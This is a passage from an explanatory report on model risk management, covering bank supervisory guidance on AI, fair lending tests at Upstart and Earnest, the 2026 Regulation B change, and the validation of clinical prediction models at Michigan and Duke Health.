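SR 26-2 also defines a model more narrowly, covering only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, as well as rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. CRA thinks the definition may exclude k-means clustering, a common method of sorting customers into similar groups. A bank that sets prices for each group could still lose money if the groups were wrong, so it would be unwise to stop checking them.

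The agencies attribute the revision to supervisory experience, comments from banks and advances in modelling. They wanted banks to concentrate on the models that matter most. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also attributes the revision to supervisors gradually applying the old guidance to things it was not meant for. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, had complained that outdated frameworks delayed AI tools for detecting fraud and preventing cyberattacks, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*.

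### Generative AI and agents

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers simpler machine learning models. Under the same footnote, banks should use their own risk management to decide what controls the excluded systems need.

There are good technical reasons to treat these systems differently. A default model gives one number per borrower, and a year later the bank knows whether the borrower defaulted. A chatbot that answers questions about mortgages can word the same answer in many ways, and often nobody finds out whether the customer acted on it. The bank usually cannot inspect the data used to train a language model it rents, and the supplier may change the model after the bank has validated it. CRA adds that simply telling banks to apply the old principles would have given them little practical help.

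Critics mainly complain that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator, according to the American Banker article, but agents often work in chains where one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input, so it is unclear who should answer for the result. The exclusion is also hard to apply. If an agent collects a borrower's documents, runs the car loan formula and sends the decision, SR 26-2 covers the formula but not the agent, although a misread payslip would make the decision just as wrong as a bad formula would. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that definitive guidance is impractical while the technology changes so fast, but argues that banks still have to deal with the risks.

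In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". In July CRA still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December. Examiners were already asking about AI in routine bank examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

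*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

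On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework that its examiners may use for generative and agentic systems. (It calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order.) The framework bases a system's risk on the consequences of failure, how much the system is allowed to do by itself and how closely people oversee it. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This sensibly corrects a gap in SR 26-2, which would probably not count the payment agent as a model.

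Under the OCC's supervisory framework, a bank may document each system's purpose, the data it can access and when a person must intervene, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The bank may also adjust the frequency and independence of validation for systems that change often or give different answers to the same question. These measures are optional, and the framework is for the OCC's examiners, not those of the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

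International banks face different rules outside the US. Under Canada's guideline, almost any algorithm that turns data into an output counts as a model, according to CRA, and Britain is also bringing AI into its guidance on model risk. A bank with branches in New York and Toronto could have to validate a chatbot as a model in Canada even though the US guidance does not cover it.

### Harm to customers

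SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" without specifying who bears them. Because it measures exposure by a model's importance to the bank's own decisions, a bank will mostly count its own losses. The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general, though its examples (financial loss, poor decisions and a damaged reputation) were also harms to the bank.

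A model can harm customers while costing the bank almost nothing. Suppose the car loan formula greatly overestimates the risk of lending to self-employed people, and the bank rejects 1,000 who would have repaid. Some of them may need a car for their work, but the bank can lend the money to other people at a similar profit. Outcomes analysis might never reveal the error, because nobody can observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

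The bank therefore needs a separate review of who could be harmed, including fair lending tests, which check whether a model disadvantages legally protected groups. CRA notes that fair lending failures can bring legal penalties, which are a financial consequence for the bank. But this gives the bank a reason to look only for harms that are illegal and likely to be discovered. The OCC's November framework lists the effect on customers as a factor a bank may consider when it rates a generative or agentic system. SR 26-2, which covers ordinary credit models, does not list customer effects among the factors that determine materiality.

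## Upstart and Earnest: fairness weighed against accuracy in lending

A bank's validators can confirm that a credit model predicts defaults well without learning whether it rejects more Black applicants than necessary. Fair lending tests check for this, but lenders seldom publish the results. Upstart, whose AI models approve and price consumer loans for banks and investors, let an outside law firm test one of its models and publish much of what it found.

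Upstart launched its platform in 2014. Its models use credit records and information about borrowers' education. The company hoped the education data would help it approve people with short credit histories. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that applicants from historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than similar applicants from elsewhere. Upstart disputed the finding. In December 2020, after talks with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, Upstart agreed with them to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, according to the firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The monitor could make recommendations but could not force Upstart to follow them.

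Upstart changed how it used education before the tests began. It switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges serving mostly one minority group were, on average, equal to the rest. If graduates of one such college earned 10% more than the average for these colleges, it would count as 10% above the overall average. The monitor tested only the changed model, so nobody outside Upstart knows whether these changes reduced any disparity.

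### Looking for proxies for race

US lending law has traditionally recognised two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment includes using race in a credit model, or using a close proxy, a variable that improves the model's predictions solely or largely because it correlates with race. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral policy puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. Such a policy was unlawful if it met no legitimate business need, or if the lender could have met that need in a less discriminatory way. A federal rule that took effect in July 2026 rejects disparate impact as a form of discrimination for most consumer credit.

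Upstart's lenders, like most lenders outside the mortgage market, did not record applicants' race. The tests therefore used each applicant's surname and where they lived to estimate the probability that they belonged to each racial group. An applicant with a 50% chance of being Black and a 50% chance of being white counted as half an applicant in each group.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second of four reports, explains how the monitor searched for proxies for race and national origin. The monitor trained simpler models to predict these characteristics from all of Upstart's variables. Accurate predictions would have meant that the variables contained a lot of information about race. The monitor scored the models on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed members of each group. Guessing from each group's share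 of borrowers scored 0.434. The two main test models scored 0.495 and 0.480, which the monitor considered too small an improvement to matter. Each individual variable scored below 0.1 on a measure of predictive strength, and the monitor would have investigated any that scored above 0.3.

These tests could miss proxies that arise when a machine learning model combines its variables. Two variables that each reveal little about race might reveal much more together. The monitor could not examine the combinations inside Upstart's model, so it could say only that it had found no evidence of close proxies.

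The monitor later tested for proxies for sex and age. Some variables were good at predicting whether a borrower was 62 or older, which is common in credit models because many of their variables measure lengths of time. The monitor found no evidence that these variables were useful mainly because they predicted age. It still recommended that Upstart limit some of them further, and Upstart agreed. One way is to treat every credit history longer than ten years as exactly ten years.

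### The adverse impact ratio

A model without any proxies can still approve one group much less often than another. The usual measure is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 400 of 1,000 Black applicants and 500 of 1,000 white applicants, the approval rates are 40% and 50%, and the ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. The monitor also uses the term "shortfall" for the number of extra approvals the first group would need to match the comparison group's rate, which is 100 here.

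US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a threshold of 0.80, as a rule of thumb for hiring. The monitor chose a stricter threshold of 0.90, which it says many financial institutions use in their own tests. If 50% of white applicants were approved, it would investigate an approval rate below 45% for Black applicants. It argued that a stricter threshold is sensible for an automated credit model because a developer can change the variables, rebuild the model and measure the effect. An employer has much more trouble predicting the effect of changing an interview.

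The ratio is less informative when a lender approves nearly everyone. If it approves 90% of one group and 95% of another, the ratio is about 0.95 and passes easily, even though applicants in the first group are twice as likely to be refused.

In data from the first quarter of 2021, Black applicants and women had lower approval rates than white applicants and men, but the ratio between the two groups' rates was below 0.90 only for Black applicants. Hispanic applicants, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and people aged 62 or older had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports that by the first quarter of 2022, Hispanic applicants were also at a disadvantage, but the ratio for Black applicants was still the only one below 0.90. The public reports omit the ratios, so readers cannot tell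 whether the figure for Black applicants was 0.89 or 0.60.

The monitor also compared interest rates, because a disparity can show up in prices instead of approvals. Upstart's model estimates the risk of default and of early repayment. Upstart's software then sets an interest rate and rejects the applicant if that rate is above the lender's maximum. If the software sets a rate of 25%, a lender with a maximum of 20% would refuse the applicant, while a lender with a maximum of 30% would approve an expensive loan. The first lender would have a larger gap in approvals and the second a larger gap in prices. Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher rates at Upstart, but the differences were below the monitor's threshold for concern.

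None of these comparisons adjusted for applicants' creditworthiness, which may seem unfair to Upstart, since a lender has good reason to refuse people who are unlikely to repay. The monitor chose this approach because adjusting for a credit score assumes that the score is the best available measure of risk, when another measure might predict repayment equally well with a smaller disparity.

The monitor stressed that a low ratio does not prove discrimination. In its experience, it was not unusual for a credit model to have a significant disparity for at least one group. Under its method, a low ratio leads to a search for a better model.

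### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A less discriminatory alternative is a different model that meets the same business need with smaller disparities between groups. To find one, the monitor removed many combinations of variables from Upstart's model, adjusted the model's settings, retrained it, and measured the accuracy and disparities of each version. It used the estimates of race to compare the versions, but none of the models used race to judge an applicant.

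The monitor would recommend an alternative only if the new model met these conditions:

- Its performance is not meaningfully worse than that of the existing model.
- It passes the other checks that a lender would normally apply, including validation.
- It creates no new significant disparity for another protected group.
- It does not significantly worsen a disparity that is already large.
- It does not predict risk much less accurately for another protected group.

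The 0.90 threshold also affects which alternatives qualify. The monitor gives a hypothetical example in which a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. The model could qualify under the monitor's conditions because 0.98 is still well above the threshold, whereas the lender would have to reject it if every small decline counted.

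The search produced two models worth discussing. The monitor compared them with Upstart's existing model using the company's own error score, where higher is worse. The score covers predictions of both default and early repayment.

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better, and at least 0.90 |
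| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Predicting default alone | About the same | Misses more defaulters, but wrongly flags fewer good borrowers |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. It thought Model 4 lost too much accuracy and worried that using it would mean lending to more people who could not repay. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended that the company apply the method to later versions. It had also not checked whether Model 2 met the monitor's last condition, which concerned accuracy for other groups.

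The profit figures probably make the alternatives look worse than they are. The monitor had to assume that the existing model's predictions were correct to calculate them, although tests on older loans suggested that all three models overestimated defaults. It was also impossible to know how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Even so, a lender would take a possible 3.6% loss of profit seriously, and the monitor acknowledged that a court might too.

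### Two tests of the same models

Upstart and the monitor could not agree on when an alternative model is accurate enough. Both used cross-validation, in which a developer divides past loans into groups, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the group left out, and repeats this until every group has served as the test. They disagreed about how to use the scores. The following numbers are invented.

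| Test group | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| 5 | 530 | 537 | 7 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The monitor's test first estimates the uncertainty in the existing model's average. The model's five scores have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, of about 22.4. Dividing this by the square root of five gives a standard error of 10, which indicates how far the average would typically move if someone repeated the test on other loans. The monitor accepts an alternative model if its average is within one standard error of the existing model's, here between 490 and 510. The alternative's average is 505, so it passes.

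Upstart's test uses only the last column. The alternative is worse in every group, by an average of 5 points, and the differences vary so little that this average is about nine times its standard error (about 0.55). If the two models were equally accurate, chance would almost never produce such a consistent gap, so the alternative fails the test.

The results differ because some groups of loans are harder to predict than others. Group 5 might contain many borrowers who unexpectedly lost their jobs, which would raise both models' errors. These differences in difficulty spread out the existing model's scores, which widens the monitor's range. Upstart removes their effect by subtracting one model's error from the other's in the same group.

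### The arguments for each test

Upstart's test is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another. The company argued that accuracy matters more to it than to an ordinary bank because it depends on money from lenders and investors who are very sensitive to errors about risk. Small losses could also add up. If Upstart accepted an alternative that was 5 points worse and used it as the baseline for the next update, it could lose another 5 points, and after several updates the total loss would be hard to dismiss as uncertainty.

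The monitor replied that a real difference can be too small to matter. Developers choose the existing model because it does well on a particular score, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse on that score. A lender that requires equal accuracy would "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, and its tests could become "window-dressing". Upstart also launches its models knowing their performance will vary, which suggests it can accept results anywhere in the expected range.

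An experiment gave the monitor some support. One model and a less discriminatory alternative were trained on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative was more accurate in two of five subsets. But the monitor had used data up to early 2021 to decide which variables to remove, so the alternative may have benefited from information about the later loans. The experiment also used a simpler model than Upstart's.

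The monitor is right that Upstart's test does not establish whether a difference matters, but the monitor's range is a poor measure of that too. It narrows as the lender makes more comparisons, and a lender's duty to adopt a fairer model should not depend on how many times it divides its data. With five groups, the monitor calculated a range of 10 points either side of the average for Upstart's real model. With the 15 or more comparisons that Upstart normally makes, the range would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2, at 4.8, would barely pass. The monitor thought 5 points was probably too narrow, because repeated tests reuse the same loans, but it did not set a fixed number for the future.

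Some lenders avoid this problem by deciding in advance how much accuracy they will give up. For example, a lender might tolerate a 5% fall in its accuracy measure before it rebuilds an ageing model, and apply the same limit to a fairer alternative. It would find it hard to reject the fairer model over a loss it already accepts in the ageing one. Upstart said that such limits might suit some lenders but did not suit its business. Yet it has its own minimum for updates, and usually replaces a model only if the new one improves the error score by at least one point, because smaller gains do not justify the cost.

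### What Upstart adopted

Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every model update, uses the 0.90 threshold, and checks its variables for proxies with a method based on the monitor's. It also applies the conditions for choosing an alternative, except the disputed accuracy standard. Upstart says its stricter approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

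Upstart also developed a newer search technique, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and helps reduce them during training. Because of the operating costs, Upstart planned to use this technique to reduce disparate impact only when the ratio was below 0.80, and a more traditional search when it was between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor recommended using the new technique in both ranges if it worked well.

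The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on accuracy. It left an unusually detailed public record of how a lender weighs fairness against performance, but the record has important gaps. For instance, Upstart's actual error score is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether 4.8 points is a 1% or a 10% loss of accuracy.

### Earnest: a settlement that prescribes a programme

Upstart volunteered for scrutiny under an agreement with its critics. The Massachusetts attorney general investigated Earnest, which makes and refinances private student loans. Earnest settled in July 2025 for $2.5 million, denying the allegations and admitting no violation.

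According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest failed to test its models for disparate impact. Until September 2017, its refinancing model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens and had no green card, before assessing whether they could repay.

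Other allegations concern missing or unreliable records. Until 2018, staff could override the model's recommendations without recording why, although written policy required senior approval. Some rejected applicants received the wrong reason because the right one was not in a drop-down menu. Earnest's policy also required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met its fair lending rules. The officer never received one, which an auditor who read only the policy would have missed.

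The settlement requires Earnest to maintain the following:

- Governance: written policies on developing and using models, reviewed at least once a year; an oversight team with a named chair; and a way for employees to report concerns about bias without retaliation.
- Testing: fair lending tests every year of its models and automatic rejection rules, with extra tests after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint. Earnest must also review its human lending decisions annually.
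- Inventory: the algorithm, training and test data, settings, dates of use and fair lending results for each model, and similar details for each automatic rejection rule.
- Decision records: documentation of every lending decision, by a model or a person, for at least four years.
- Account data: each applicant's information, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it, the decision, the price, and whether the borrower later fell behind or defaulted.
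- Rejection notices: methods to ensure that Earnest uses models people can interpret and that it can check the accuracy of every reason it gives.

Earnest may no longer use a college's rank or default rate in its models, or reject people automatically for lacking a green card. It had 180 days to review its compliance, then further deadlines to correct any failures and report to the attorney general. It must then report annually for three more years, and the attorney general can ask for the underlying data on Massachusetts customers.

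These records would let an investigator reconstruct individual decisions and compare groups, which the attorney general could not easily have done with Earnest's earlier overrides. But the settlement sets no threshold at which an adverse impact ratio should trigger concern, and no rule for how much accuracy Earnest should give up to reduce a disparity. Earnest must ensure that its models comply with fair lending law, but that law has no precise rule for weighing accuracy against disparity, which Upstart and its monitor disagreed about.

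### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in all kinds of lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, removed disparate impact from it. The change took effect on 21 July, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

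The bureau argues that the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics covers the reasons for a decision, not its effects. It also argues that liability for effects could push lenders to balance race in ways that violate the Constitution. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally or use neutral criteria as proxies that they design or apply with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging a protected group.

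The new rule removes much of the federal legal basis for the dispute at Upstart. The monitor had relied on official commentary under which a practice could be illegal if a lender's needs could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means. The bureau has replaced that passage. Lenders can still search for fairer models, but those that make only personal loans now have less reason to fear a federal regulator if they don't.

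The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to disadvantaged groups. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. Upstart had proposed such a programme during the monitorship, with lower rates for applicants from certain groups, which it would identify partly by where applicants lived. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse the programme or help design it.

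### What survives in housing and state law

Mortgages and other home loans also come under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that people can bring disparate impact claims under the Act, and the CFPB's rule does not change that. Mortgage lenders therefore still have a federal legal reason to look for less discriminatory models. The Act generally does not help applicants who are refused a student loan.

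State law can cover such loans. Greenberg Traurig cites New York and Illinois as examples of states where courts and agencies have interpreted state law to allow disparate impact claims over credit. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule. In the Earnest case, the Massachusetts attorney general relied partly on ECOA, but also alleged that using the college default rate was an unfair practice under state consumer law. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending.

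The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down one of these state protections, New Jersey's new disparate impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. The monitor's method at Upstart partly avoids this objection, because its alternative models did not use race to judge applicants. But the monitor did use estimates of race to choose between models, which a court could see as race-conscious.

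Other lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule itself. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community development groups sued in federal court in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing them. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which helped to set up the Upstart monitorship, also represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls the case the second against the rule. Borrowers can also sue lenders directly under ECOA and argue that the Act covers disparate impact, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law.

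## Duke Health: testing clinical models where they will be used

Upstart and its monitor disagreed about small differences in accuracy between models tested on the same company's loans. A hospital that buys a model faces more uncertainty, because the developer usually tested it on other hospitals' patients. Those patients may have been younger or less ill, and their doctors may have ordered blood tests at different times. A model can work where its developers built it and fail elsewhere. It can also become less accurate at the same hospital as patients and treatments change.

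Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, tests models in stages on its own patients before relying on them. The history of a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why a hospital would do this.

### Epic's sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses a patient's record to calculate a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

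Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, then tested it on their own patients. Their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covers 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers compared the model's past scores with the patients' outcomes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

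They used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the model separated patients with sepsis from those without it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

With the alert set at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases, so about 12% of its flags were correct, and missed the other 1,709 cases (67%). Doctors treated most of the 843 patients promptly without its help. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged hospitalisations. The work of responding to alerts is called the alert burden, and staff may start to ignore alerts if it becomes too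 heavy.

Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Hospitals use billing codes to get paid, and the codes are a poor guide to when an illness began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could be credited with predicting what the doctor already suspected.

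Michigan's result did not reliably predict performance at other hospitals either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). This version combines many decision trees instead of using one formula, and it is trained using a clinical definition of sepsis based on organ damage and suspected infection. Hospitals can also train it on their own records.

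*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it to their own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, and it did better at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

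| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis wrongly flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Michigan and Oregon contributed only specialist teaching hospitals, where patients often have complicated illnesses and more of them develop sepsis after admission. Wong and colleagues think such cases are harder to predict.

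The study is good evidence that the new version is better, but it may overstate the model's accuracy. Its definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors ordered antibiotics and tests, and an alert could prompt those orders. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives, and it gives no information about hospitals that skip the local adjustment.

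In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### One model, two rates of disease

As with the water company's leak detector, a smaller share of alerts is correct when the condition is rare. A model with the same error rates at two hospitals can therefore have very different shares of alerts that are false. Suppose a model flags 60% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of patients without sepsis unflagged (its specificity), and two hospitals each use it on 10,000 patients.

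| | City hospital | Suburban hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 800 (8%) | 200 (2%) |
| Cases caught | 480 | 120 |
| False alarms | 920 | 980 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 66% | 89% |
| Alerts for each case caught | 2.9 | 9.2 |

Nurses at the suburban hospital must check about nine patients to find one case of sepsis, and may reasonably conclude that the alerts are not worth their time. The hospital could raise the alert threshold. If this increased specificity to 97% and reduced sensitivity to 40%, false alarms would fall from 980 to 294, but the model would miss another 40 cases.

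Real hospitals differ in both disease rates and error rates. MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis rate of the four systems, but a larger share of its alerts were correct than at Michigan because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of its patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. At Michigan's error rate, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct. MetroHealth could not have predicted its share of correct alerts from its sepsis rate alone.

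Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts about the same patient for a set period, such as eight hours. Wong and colleagues found that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but the remaining alerts would be no more likely to be right.

### Registration at Duke

Duke requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. They register it with Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. The rule covers machine learning models, formulas that clinicians have agreed on, and tools based on standard medical guidelines. This is broader than US bank supervisors' definition of a model, which makes sense in a hospital because even a simple formula for a drug dose can kill a patient if it is wrong.

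Compulsory registration works only if staff recognise what they have to register. Parker, Economou and Silcox (2024), in *AI Governance in Health Systems*, found that health systems with such programmes still miss some tools. AI is especially hard to notice when a supplier adds it to software the hospital already uses.

Michael Pencina, Duke Health's chief data scientist, and Eric Poon, its chief health information officer, lead the oversight committee. According to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*, it also includes the chairs of its specialist subcommittees, which cover subjects including regulation, evaluation and implementation. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) reported in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* that the programme had started adding models in January 2021 and was managing 52. Duke does not appear to have published a newer count,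 and this one does not show how many models the committee refused or sent back.

Duke has a fast track with its own list of evidence, so other algorithms presumably get a fuller review. The fast-track forms do not include the criteria for qualifying. Bryan Health, another hospital system, is more open about how it sorts proposed tools. A working group decides whether a tool needs a full review. In a full review, five teams, including clinical and legal, each use their own 12 questions.

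### From development to general use

A model at Duke goes through four phases, which Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026) describe in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*:

1. In model development, the team builds the model and tests it on past patients.
2. In silent evaluation, the model runs on current patients, but clinicians see no alerts.
3. In effectiveness evaluation, a small group of users works with the model, and the team compares its performance and their use of it with an existing standard.
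4. In general deployment, the model becomes part of ordinary care, with regular monitoring.

In 2024, Duke Health published draft lists of evidence for three checkpoints in the fast track: the *Impact Potential Checkpoint*, the *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* and the *Sustained Impact Checkpoint*.

| Checkpoint | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Impact potential | Tests on past patients; a definition of the correct answer for each patient; a check of some patients' charts; likely effects of false alarms and missed cases; what clinicians will do with each output; for bought tools, published evidence and a plan for local tests |
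| Real-world readiness | Results on current patients; missing data; updated risks and remedies; training for users; a fact sheet they can consult; a monitoring plan with measures of fairness, and criteria for updating or retiring the tool |
| Sustained impact | A current report on performance, effects on care and use by staff; another check of charts; changes to the tool or its monitoring |

Duke calls these items "potential supportive evidence", so a team may be able to leave some out. None of the three lists deals specifically with the step from a limited trial to general use, when a mistake could affect many more patients. But the criteria for retiring a tool are a good idea, because a team that has agreed in advance to withdraw a model if it catches fewer than half of all cases will find it harder to justify keeping it if that happens.

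### Silent running

Silent running can reveal faults that tests on past records miss. Suppose a hospital's model uses a blood test result, which old records list under the time a nurse took the blood. In daily use, the laboratory may need two more hours to produce the result, so the model would have to make its 9 o'clock prediction without a result that the old records list at 9 o'clock. A silent run would expose this delay before any clinician relied on the model.

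Silent testing also keeps the model from influencing its own results, because nobody reacts to its output. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the correct warning will look like a false alarm. Alerts could also make the model look better, as they may have done in the study of Epic's second version.

*DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a system for running models at Stanford Health Care and reports a silent test of 12 models that predict laboratory results. The researchers concluded that such tests are feasible and necessary, because performance measured in live use varies.

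But a silent run cannot show whether clinicians will act on an alert or whether acting on it helps patients, so Duke follows it with a limited trial. Silent running also takes longer than a test on old records, and a hospital that already depends on a model may be unable to switch it off for a clean comparison. The four systems in the sepsis study had this problem.

### Monitoring and safety reports

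A model's performance can drift after approval. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes automatic monitoring for medical AI, describes Duke's approach as periodic human review with no specified method for detecting drift. The comparison is meant to show AEGIS's advantages, but Duke's published lists support the criticism, because they leave each team to propose what to measure and how often.

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) reports that Duke also looks for harm through its ordinary patient safety reporting system. Staff can flag that an AI tool may have been involved in an event. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team then join the usual investigation, along with the tool's clinical and model owners. The reviewer records the severity, cause and remedy, even if nobody was hurt, and the owners carry out the remedy. Other complaints, such as a tool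 that does not fit into the working day, go into a separate record.

This is less work for nurses than a second reporting system would be, but it depends on someone suspecting the AI. Patients and their families often notice harm first, and they usually do not know that the hospital is using an AI tool. It is also hard to report an alert that the tool failed to raise, because the nurse sees nothing unusual. Duke therefore also needs the monitoring reports.

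### When the prediction is accurate but the target is wrong

A model can be accurate and still treat people unfairly, as with the low-income patients in Microsoft's guide. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm ranked patients by predicted healthcare costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system in the study spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

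Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Suppose two patients have the same heart disease, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other, who lives far from a clinic, will cost $6,000. A model that predicts both figures exactly will rank the second patient lower. A reviewer therefore has to question the choice of target, and can do so at Duke's first checkpoint, where the team must define the correct answer against which it will test the model. The reviewer should object if the team chooses cost when the model's purpose is to find people who need care.

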